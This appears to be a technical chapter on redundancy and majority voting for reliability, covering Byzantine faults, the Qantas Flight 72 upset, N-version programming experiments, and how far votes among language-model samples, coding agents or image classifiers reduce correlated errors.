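Dependence between units harms some arrangements and helps others. Julitz, Tordeux and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Redundant M-Out-Of-N Architectures With Dependent Components*, simulated the lifetimes of three units with increasing dependence. Dependence shortened the life of a system that needs one working unit and lengthened the life of a system that needs all three, because failures that coincide interrupt it less often. Results for two-out-of-three systems were mixed. When a shared cause made all three units fail together, the median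 lifetime did not change, because 3*p*² − 2*p*³, the probability that the system has failed if units fail independently with probability *p*, equals *p* when *p* is ½. But a safety system has to work while *p* is far below ½, where a shared cause always makes a two-out-of-three vote less reliable.

### The voter and its inputs

Every output passes through the voter, so the voter's failures add directly to the total. If the voter gives a wrong output with probability 10⁻⁶, it contributes 33 times as much as the independent double failures. Designers can keep the voter very simple, or protect it with an arithmetic code as Hoffmann and colleagues did. Theoretical work often assumes that such logic is reliable. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) shows what a receiver built from unreliable parts can achieve, but only if its decoding and control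 logic is reliable. When all the logic is unreliable, the paper proves a limit on the receiver's performance but not that any design reaches it.

Another solution is to have several voters, for example one in each computer. These voters must then work from the same values, but a faulty unit may send different values to different voters. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals trying to agree on a plan while some of them are traitors.

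Three units cannot tolerate one faulty unit that may send false or inconsistent messages. Suppose unit A sends a command to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. B received "open", but C reports that A sent "close". Either C is faulty and misreported a correct message, or A is faulty and sent two different ones. B receives the same messages in both cases, and it must obey A if A is healthy, so it must choose "open" in both. By the same argument, C must obey the "close" that it received. When A is the faulty unit, the two healthy units therefore do opposite things.

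A fourth unit solves the problem. A sends its value to B, C and D, each of them passes on what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three values. If D is faulty, B still holds two correct copies out of three. If A is faulty and sends three different values, B, C and D still agree because they end up with the same three values and apply the same rule to them. In general, tolerating *f* faulty units takes at least 3*f* + 1 units. If fewer were enough, three units could each imitate a third of a larger group and so solve the problem that three units cannot solve. The number of units and messages needed rises quickly, and Lamport and colleagues' method for two faults takes seven units and more than a hundred messages for each value.

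Connecting all the units to the same wire does not help, because a weak signal can look like a 0 to one unit and a 1 to another. If each unit signs its messages with a code that the others can check but not produce, C cannot misreport what A sent, and three units are enough. Against random faults, the chance of producing a valid signature by accident follows the same 2⁻ʳ rule as check bits.

Agreement on an input ensures only that all healthy computers use the same reading, which will be wrong if the sensor is broken. The system therefore also needs several sensors and a rule for choosing among their readings.

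### Qantas Flight 72

*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on the 2008 upset, explains how having three air data units failed to protect the A330 from false angles of attack sent by one of them.

The flight control computers compared the three units' values 25 times a second. If one value differed from the median (the middle value) by more than a threshold for over a second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight. For most measurements they then used the median, which a single wrong value cannot shift far. For the angle of attack, they used the average of sensors 1 and 2, because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. In a sideslip, the two right-hand sensors could both be off by the same amount and outvote the left one, which might be closer to the truth.

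To keep a bad reading out of this average, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds whenever sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median. They then used the current average for one sample, without comparing it with the median or applying the usual limit on how fast it could change.

On Flight 72, a false spike from unit 1 started this holding period. The spike lasted less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit. Another spike was present when the period ended. The computers averaged its 50.6° with the correct 2.3° from unit 2 and got 26°, which looked like an imminent stall. They moved the elevators 10° in the nose-down direction. The median of the three units' values would still have been close to 2.3°.

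Redundancy among the computers did not prevent the pitch-downs either. Each computer had a command channel and a monitoring channel that repeated its calculations, with software that different teams had written from the same specification. Because the two channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, their results disagreed, and the first computer lost control of the elevators within about two seconds, after the aircraft had already pitched down. Less than three minutes later, another computer following the same rule commanded a second, milder pitch-down.

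The designers had considered two air data units failing in the same way at once, and rated it extremely improbable. The *p*² term describes this kind of event. On Flight 72 one faulty unit was enough to cause the upset, so the relevant rate was that of a single failure. The ATSB knew of three cases of this fault in over 128 million hours of unit operation, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and one of the three caused an upset. The faulty unit had marked the false angles as valid, and none of its built-in tests could detect this kind of error.

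The design still met its numerical target. The ATSB classed the event as hazardous, one step below catastrophic. The limit it quotes for hazardous events is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, nearly three times the rate estimated earlier from this one upset. Airbus has nevertheless redesigned the rule, and according to the ATSB, wrong data from any one of the three units can no longer affect it.

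## Do separately written programs fail independently?

Copies of a program share its mistakes, so N-version programming instead uses versions that several teams write from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and a voter outputs the majority answer. According to Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995), Avizienis and Chen proposed the idea in 1977.

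If three versions fail independently, each on one demand in a thousand, the two-out-of-three formula gives a vote that fails on about three demands in a million. Designers could then reach very low failure rates with ordinary programs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a proposal to get the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

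The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs on different microprocessors and disconnected if the results differed for too long. Swedish State Railways used two such programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when they disagreed. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), the company objected that keeping teams apart restricts the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements.

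### Why independent teams do not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that the versions can fail together far more often than the formula predicts, even if the teams work in complete isolation. Of all the programs that teams might write for a specification, let *t*(*x*) be the fraction that fail on input *x*. This is also the probability that a randomly picked version fails on *x*, so it measures how hard the input is.

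Take two versions written separately and one particular input. Knowing that one version fails on this input tells us nothing about the other, because we already know how hard the input is. Both therefore fail on it with probability *t*(*x*)². In operation the inputs vary, so we average over them. A single version fails with probability E[*t*], the average of *t*, and both fail with probability E[*t*²], the average of its square. The variance of *t* is defined as E[*t*²] − E[*t*]², which gives

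$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t^2] = E[t]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t).$$

Independent failures would give only the term E[*t*]². The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes the average pair fail together more often than independent units would.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails with probability 0.1 on hard inputs and never on the rest. Each version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ overall. If the failures of two versions were independent, they would fail together with probability 10⁻⁶. They actually fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times as often, because if one version fails, the input must be hard, and the other version fails on one in ten hard inputs.

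A vote among three such versions fails with probability 0.028 on a hard input and 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ overall. The overall probability is 3.6 times lower than for one version, but it would be more than 300 times lower if the versions failed independently.

Adding versions makes a majority vote more reliable if every input causes fewer than half of the possible programs to fail, but the improvement is slow. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a version fails on average with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. Five versions that failed independently would bring the vote's failure probability below 10⁻⁹, but because inputs vary in difficulty, it takes seventeen. If some inputs cause more than half of the programs to fail, adding versions makes the vote worse on those inputs, as it does for replicas that are each wrong 60% of the time. The vote's failure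 probability then cannot fall below a floor set by how often such inputs occur, however many versions are added.

Eckhardt and Lee count a vote as failed whenever most versions are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ and the voter could detect the disagreement. Their result describes the average over all pairs of programs that teams might write, so two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs or on exactly the same ones. Nobody can measure *t*(*x*) for a new project, since that would take a large number of programs written to the same specification. The theory therefore shows that the failure probability calculated by assuming independence is too optimistic on average, but it does not give a replacement.

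### Making the methods different

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the argument to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or test procedures. Inputs that are hard with method A may be easy with method B, so each method has its own *t*. The probability that a version from each fails is

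$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t_A]\,E[t_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(t_A, t_B).$$

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the pair does better than independent units.

In the example above, suppose each method has its own 1% of hard inputs. If these are the same inputs for both, the pair fails with probability 10⁻⁴, as before. If a tenth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the probability is 10⁻⁵. It reaches the independent value of 10⁻⁶ only when the overlap falls to one in a hundred, which is what chance would produce. With no overlap, the pair never fails.

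Negative covariance does occur. In a reactor protection project that Bishop describes, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote versions of the same program, and researchers later switched the faults back on to measure how often pairs of them coincided. Some pairs coincided much less often than independent faults would. In these pairs, one fault could only turn a 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a 1 into a 0, so at least one program always gave the right answer. But the researchers learned this by examining finished programs with known faults, and Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application.

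Using different methods can also increase the chance of failure. If method B is much worse than method A, one version from each may fail together more often than two versions from A. With two-out-of-three voting, mixing methods can make the system less reliable even when all the methods produce equally reliable versions.

### The launch interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write the same program, which decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The program checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether some points fit in a circle of a given size, and combines them into one decision. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results. Each student's version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. All 27 versions then ran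 on a million more random tests, and a version failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. If failures were independent, we would expect two or more programs to fail together on about 126 tests, given their individual failure rates. They failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

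Every shared fault found in the first analysis involved both universities, so the students had not copied each other's mistakes. One Virginia version failed 2,297 times and one Irvine version failed 936 times. If the two versions had failed independently, they would have failed together about twice, but they failed together 325 times.

Some of the shared faults were mathematical oversights. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding.

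About half the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch the random slips, leaving the misconceptions that programmers share. If so, careful testing of each version would reduce the failure rate but make the remaining failures more alike.

They limited their conclusion to this one program. They said that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation assuming independent failures predicts, not that it fails.

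### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph were the main critics of the experiment, and their objections were strong. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). Avizienis wrote that the results "uniquely take the measure of the quality of their casual programming process". Others objected that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that the definition of failure ignored whether the wrong answers matched. They also argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the versions went into use.

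Knight and Leveson reply that their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the critics' own experiments. They concede that this comparison may be unfair, because the other experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs. The students had tested their programs before submitting them, and the acceptance test was kept light so that it would not filter out the faults under study. Voting on each of the 241 results separately gave the same outcome. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a student with no professional experience.

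The critics also pointed to a later flight-control experiment in which teams using six programming languages produced very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson reply that nobody in that experiment measured whether the versions failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. They add that its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the designs were nearly identical. A NASA experiment with 20 versions, in which Kelly took part, tested for independence and also rejected it.

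Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on the question they asked. It is less clear how far their figures apply to other programs, and Bishop identifies a feature of the launch problem that may exaggerate the dependence between failures. Suppose an output is "yes" if any one of many conditions holds. One program computes one condition wrongly on 1% of inputs, and another program computes a different condition wrongly on 1% of inputs, independently. If some other condition holds, the output is "yes" and neither error shows. If the other conditions are all false for one input in ten, each program visibly fails on one input in 1,000, and both fail on one in 100,000. That is ten times the rate expected if the visible failures were independent, even though the underlying errors are.

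Bishop calls this error masking. It is one reason some inputs are more difficult than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. The launch program combines its conditions through many such steps, so Bishop suspects the program is close to a worst case.

Bishop also reports that stricter development helped. In a later flight-control experiment with Rockwell, 11 of 12 versions had no known faults after two rounds of acceptance testing. Any three of the 12 therefore included at least two without known faults, so the known faults could not make a majority vote fail. The improvement came from having fewer faulty programs, so it doesn't show that the faults remaining in a less successful project would be independent.

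### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct programs by themselves, have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five agent systems running 23 models in total, and asked each model for a program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations of model and language, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. These 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

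| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures per million, average version | about 700 | 387 |
| Failures per million, worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Failures per million, average vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

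These versions did not fail independently either. The last row is calculated from the 115 coincidences expected under independence. The 48 versions form 1,128 pairs, so this is about 0.1 coincidences per pair. A set of three versions contains three pairs and should therefore fail about 0.3 times in a million. The real sets failed 131 times on average, so voting reduced failures about threefold instead of more than a thousandfold.

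The agents' programs failed together on fewer tests than the students' programs, yet voting helped them much less. The number of shared failures is misleading because it counts a test that two versions fail the same as one that eighteen fail. Nine in ten of the students' shared failures involved only two to four of the 27 versions. Among the agents, about 18 of the 48 versions appear to share one mistake that made them all fail on the same 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 possible sets of three versions, 5,452 failed at least once, which is close to the 5,406 sets that contain at least two of any given 18 versions. No set failed more than 419 times.

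Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The likely mistake is that many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) fit in a circle of radius 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. If the given radius is 3, a program that makes this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

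With *t* set to 18/48, or 0.375, on those 419 inputs and to zero elsewhere, Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives a probability of 0.316 that a majority of three versions is wrong on any given hard input. It predicts 133 failures per million, against the measured 131. Using five versions would lower the prediction only to 115.

Changing the language or the agent did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs written in different languages in which both versions failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues also found an ambiguity in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had believed free of such problems. The specification allows two ways of measuring an angle that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but differ slightly under the rounding rule that every program had to use.

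Even so, 11,844 of the 17,296 sets of three never failed. Most of them, 10,296, contained at least two of the 27 versions that never failed, so the majority was always right. Of the 7,000 sets with at least two faulty versions, 1,548 (22%) never failed, because their members' failures never coincided.

The study covers a single specification, with one program per combination of agent, model and language. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a much wider range of tasks. They had 12 models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem, and simulated majority votes. They counted a vote as reliable on a problem only if it passed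 every test.

A single program was reliable 88% of the time, a vote of three 90% and a vote of five 91%. Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how reliable each vote would have been if the programs failed independently and every test were equally hard. Votes of five achieved 44% of the possible gain over a single program, which implies that they would have been reliable roughly 95% of the time under those conditions. When all five programs came from the same model, they achieved 24% of the possible gain. The best pairing of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% with five programs.

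Mixing models helped more than mixing languages, while varying the prompt made almost no difference, even when one prompt told the model to be unconventional. But no mixture beat the best model, GPT-OSS, which was reliable 98% of the time alone and 97% of the time in votes with its strongest partner. Similarly, in Ron and colleagues' data, none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed a test. In either study, a designer who could identify the best model or agent in advance would gain nothing from voting.

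Failures that look different can also have the same cause. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem about which squares of a grid connect, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw of using overall quantities, such as the grid's size, instead of the actual layout.

The contest problems had clear specifications and one right answer each, which should favour independence. On the other hand, the 12 models did not include the largest available, and the stronger ones had less correlated failures. In both studies the models wrote programs, which testers could run a million times. Models that answer directly can also share errors, but they are harder to test this way.

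### What voting still buys

Voting reduced the average failure rate in all these experiments. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports a 19-fold reduction for the students' programs. For the NASA versions, the factor ranged from 2 to 64, depending on which sensors had failed. The size of the gain is hard to predict. In the NASA data, it was smallest where the single versions were most reliable. When Littlewood, Popov and Strigini removed the worst of the students' programs one by one, the factor fell from 19 to 7 and eventually rose to more than 90. A gain measured on mediocre programs is therefore weak evidence of the gain to expect from good ones.

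The most dependable benefit is protection against an unusually bad version. The worst of the agents' programs failed 10,469 times in a million, and the worst set of three failed 419 times. A team that doesn't know whether its only program is average or the worst has good reason to want two more.

An average is a poor guide to a particular system, though. Suppose that among a million inputs, versions A and B fail together on 500, B and C on another 500, and A and C on 500 more. Each version fails 1,000 times, but the vote fails 1,500 times. Some of the sets of three in Knight and Leveson's data were considerably less reliable than some single versions. Without evidence about coincident failures, knowing that each of three versions fails on one demand in a thousand doesn't justify claiming even that failure rate for the vote, let alone three in a million.

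A system with a safe state can instead use two versions and stop when they disagree, so one correct version is enough. Bishop considers the case where half of all versions are fault-free. A pair then contains at least one fault-free version three-quarters of the time, while three versions contain a fault-free majority half the time, which is no better than a single version.

Testers can also compare versions before a system enters service, by running them on many inputs and investigating each disagreement. They don't need to work out the right answers in advance. Bishop reports that researchers found 31 of 33 known faults when they retested the reactor protection programs this way. But the method misses a fault when the versions give the same wrong answer. For example, any two of the 18 agent versions with the circle mistake would very probably give the same wrong answer on all 419 inputs,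 so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

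## How far do several learned models correct one another?

The coding agents in the previous section wrote programs that then did the work. A learned component can also answer directly, for example by naming a traffic sign or choosing the next step in a task, and a voter can compare the answers of several such components. How much this helps depends mostly on whether a model gets a given input wrong only occasionally or every time.

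### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

A language model draws each word at random from a set of probabilities, so it can give different answers, called samples, to the same question. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draws are. An image classifier normally has no such randomness, so identical copies make the same mistakes, which a vote among the copies doesn't catch.

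A large enough vote over a model's samples removes occasional errors on inputs where the most common answer is right. On inputs where the most common answer is wrong, the model repeats the error, and voting makes a wrong result more likely.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It is always right on 70 of them, right 70% of the time on another 20, and right 30% of the time on the last 10. With one sample per question, it gets 70 + 14 + 3 = 87 right on average. A majority vote over very many samples per question gets 90 right, because it removes all errors on the 20 questions but loses the three correct answers on the last 10. More samples cannot raise accuracy above 90%, the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one.

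With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win, as in consensus voting. *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a large vote this holds no matter how scattered the wrong answers are.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured how much voting improves accuracy. They ran 13 open-weight language models with up to 30 samples per question. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 samples was right on 54.4% of the problems. But going from two samples to 30 raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 percentage points. They calculated that, across five question sets, voting over an unlimited number of samples would gain only 0.4 to 1.2 points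 over a single sample.

They also proved a limit on the gain. Let *a* be the accuracy of a single sample, and let *r* be the correlation between two samples of the same model, which is 0 if every question is equally hard and 1 if the model always repeats its errors. If answers are either right or wrong in one way, a large vote can change the accuracy by at most

$$2a(1-a)(1-r).$$

Suppose a sample answers a question correctly with probability *q*. A vote over many samples moves this probability to 0 or 1, whichever is closer, so it changes by the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. That change is never more than 2*q*(1 − *q*), and averaging this bound over all questions gives the limit. For a model with 99% accuracy and *r* = 0.8, the limit is about 0.4 percentage points, so voting can reduce its error rate from 1% to about 0.6% at best. The correlation *r* measures the same variation in difficulty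 that makes separately written programs fail together.

Most of these models had to answer before explaining their reasoning. Two of them reasoned first regardless of the instructions, and voting over 30 samples instead of using one raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. The other models changed by between −1 and +1 point. Reasoning gives each sample more chances to make a different mistake, so more of the errors vary between samples. In a test on one model, raising the temperature made the answers more diverse, but the added variety was in wrong answers and the vote was no more accurate.

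Models can also read each other's answers and revise their own. In teams of five, two rounds of revision raised accuracy on the school problems from 34% to 62%. The gain was almost the same with one partner (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points). Fortuna and Bertalanič suspect that much of the gain came from the chance to reason before answering again, but they did not test a model revising alone. Six of the 13 models were significantly less accurate in teams of 30 than in teams of five.

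Averaging has the same limit when the output is a number. If a model's estimates for an input scatter around a value that is wrong by *b*, with variance σ², the average of *N* samples has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

More samples shrink only the second term. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured both terms on rough estimation problems, where an answer can be wrong by several powers of ten. The repeated part, *b*², made up 87% of the squared error. The share was still 82% after they removed problems with implausible reference answers.

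### A million steps without an error

Voting works best when nearly all errors vary. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each move was a separate task for GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The model received the previous move, the position of the disks and a rule for choosing the next move, and returned that move and the new position.

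A voter collected samples until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. With *k* = 3, for example, voting ends after the sequence right, right, wrong, right, right, because the right answer then leads by four votes to one.

Suppose each sample is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that all wrong samples give the same answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones and the swapped one has *k* more wrong votes than right ones, so the original is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, whatever their length, so the right answer wins that many times as often as the wrong one. The probability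 that a step goes wrong is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}}.$$

If *p* is 0.99 and the required lead *k* is 3, a step goes wrong with probability 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, and a million steps all succeed with probability 0.36. At *k* = 4, the step error falls to 1.04 × 10⁻⁸ and the probability that all million steps succeed rises to 0.99. Each extra vote in the lead divides the error by 99, so *k* has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At *k* = 4 the method needs about 4.1 samples per step on average, because most votes end after the first four samples agree. A simple majority vote needs nine samples to reach a similar error rate.

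GPT-4.1 mini did better than in this example, making about one error per 1,000 answers of ordinary length. Meyerson and colleagues chose *k* = 3, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. With the same error rate and *k* = 2, its probability of success would have been only about 0.35.

The formula assumes that the right answer is the most common one at every step. Suppose instead that at one step in 100,000 the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. A million-step task then contains about ten such steps. The vote picks the wrong answer at each of them with probability 0.77 at *k* = 3 and 0.98 at *k* = 10, so raising *k* increases the expected number of errors toward ten. At *k* = 3, the chance of completing the task without an error is less than one in a million.

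The puzzle avoided this problem because its steps are nearly all alike. The rule in the prompt has only two cases. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk to the next peg, and otherwise it makes the only legal move with another disk. A model that usually follows this rule will usually follow it at any given step. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on each of 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. This was encouraging, but if the most common answer were wrong at ten of the million steps, a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 9% chance of including any of them.

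Even here, a few steps were much harder than the rest. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some samples reversed this order, treated disk 14 as the top of its peg and moved disk 13 onto it. These samples wrote the resulting position in two ways, so the voter counted them as two answers, which split the wrong votes.

To reduce such repeated errors, the system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. When Meyerson and colleagues kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two expected from independent errors. Discarding those answers removed many of these shared errors.

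Another, less uniform task required the model to break up a multiplication by itself before solving the parts. Voting raised the success rate to 100% for five-digit numbers and to the target of 95% for six-digit numbers.

### Different models with the same wrong answers

Using different models could help if each repeats different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to another 12,032. For pairs of models, they measured how often the two gave the same answer when both were wrong.

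| Set of models | Same wrong answer, measured | Same wrong answer, random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models, four options per question | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models, mostly ten options per question | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to any reader. But a voter accepts a wrong answer whenever enough models share it, whatever the reason. A four-option question has three wrong values, but the models agreed on wrong answers as often as the earlier formula for two units predicts when there are fewer than two.

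Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Buying from two suppliers does not guarantee different errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Newer and stronger models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, well above the average model's score of about 0.75. However, four models scored higher than the vote, and the best, Gemini 3.1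 Pro, reached 0.905. If 15 models of average accuracy had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote could not identify the right answer. Manrique and colleagues conclude that better models or access to legal sources will improve reliability and that consensus will not. Their evidence comes from a vote that counted every model equally, so a weighted vote might do better. Some of the shared errors came from flawed questions. A few referred to a document that the models did not have, and one contained a contradictory answer option.

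### The effective number of voters

A common way to summarise correlated errors is to ask how many independent voters a group is worth. If *N* voters have the same accuracy and each pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average vote is 1 + (*N* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be for independent voters. The group therefore has the same variance as a smaller group of independent voters, whose size is

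$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

Fortuna and Bertalanič found an average correlation *r* of 0.78 between samples from one model. At that correlation, five samples are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.78) = 1.2 independent voters, and 30 samples are equivalent to 1.3. Adding more samples cannot raise this number above 1/*r*, which is also about 1.3.

This number describes the spread of the votes but does not determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and are each wrong 10% of the time. The first is wrong 40% of the time on a quarter of the questions and never wrong on the rest. The second is always wrong on one question in 28 and wrong one time in 15 on the others. Both have *r* = 1/3, so any number of samples from either model is equivalent to at most three independent voters. But a majority vote over many samples is always right for the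 first model and wrong on 3.6% of the questions for the second.

The formula also ignores differences in accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič searched for the best combination of five different models and found one equivalent to 2.0 independent voters, far more than five samples of one model. The combination scored 83.2%, above the 61.0% of its average member but below the 86.8% its strongest member scored alone. A vote among five weaker models from different developers also scored below its best member, at 39.8% compared with about 42%.

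Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated the error that remains when the number of models is unlimited. In their model of true-or-false questions, each language model has a hidden score for each question and errs if the score falls below a threshold. The score is partly shared by all the models and partly individual, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two models. In a large group the individual parts cancel out, so the majority is wrong whenever the shared part alone is bad enough to make most models err. If each model has accuracy α, this happens with probability

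$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. For models with 99% accuracy, the remaining error is about one in 2,000 if ρ is 0.5 and one in ten million if ρ is 0.2. It reaches 10⁻⁹ only if ρ is about 0.15. (The hidden correlation ρ is not the same number as *r*, which measures the correlation between actual errors.)

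Such figures are hard to use as a bound because small changes in ρ change the result by many powers of ten. Designers would have to estimate ρ from errors frequent enough to count, then assume that the normal distribution still describes the rare questions that nearly every model gets wrong. On real questions, a few shared misconceptions could make that assumption false without changing the measured correlation much.

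### Refusing to answer without enough agreement

A voter can also require more than a simple majority and give no answer otherwise. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues asked 50 copies of the language model Llama 3 70B to multiply numbers without showing their work. As they raised the number of copies that had to agree, the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 61% to 88%. On longer expressions with several operations, it rose from 48% to 65%. The system answered fewer questions as a result, which reduces availability, but in some applications a person can handle the rest.

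Even with strict voting, 12% of the accepted multiplications were wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, all 50 copies agree on it with probability 0.5%, so requiring a unanimous vote almost always catches the error. If it gives that answer 99% of the time, they all agree 61% of the time. Strict voting therefore misses many of the errors that a model makes consistently.

### Traffic signs

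Perception systems usually get their variety from different networks, since each network gives one answer per image. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues trained three image classifiers on the same collection of German traffic signs. The classifiers got 4.0%, 7.9% and 7.0% of 12,630 test images wrong, an average of 6.3%. Across the three pairs of classifiers, shared errors averaged 37% of the worse classifier's errors.

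Two given classifiers therefore err together on about 0.37 × 6.3% = 2.3% of images, about six times as often as independent classifiers would. For a vote of three, adding up the three pairs gives 7.0%, but this triple-counts the images on which all three are wrong. Those images make up 0.9% of the total under Wen and colleagues' model, and subtracting them twice leaves 5.3%. By this estimate, the vote is slightly better than the average classifier but worse than the best one. Like Eckhardt and Lee's theory, the estimate counts the vote as failed whenever at least two classifiers are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

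Wen and colleagues instead calculate a failure rate of 1.1% for the vote. This cannot be right, because the vote fails at least as often as any given pair of classifiers errs together. Their formula for this case appears to multiply by the error rate one time too many. The result happens to nearly equal the failure rate of three independent classifiers.

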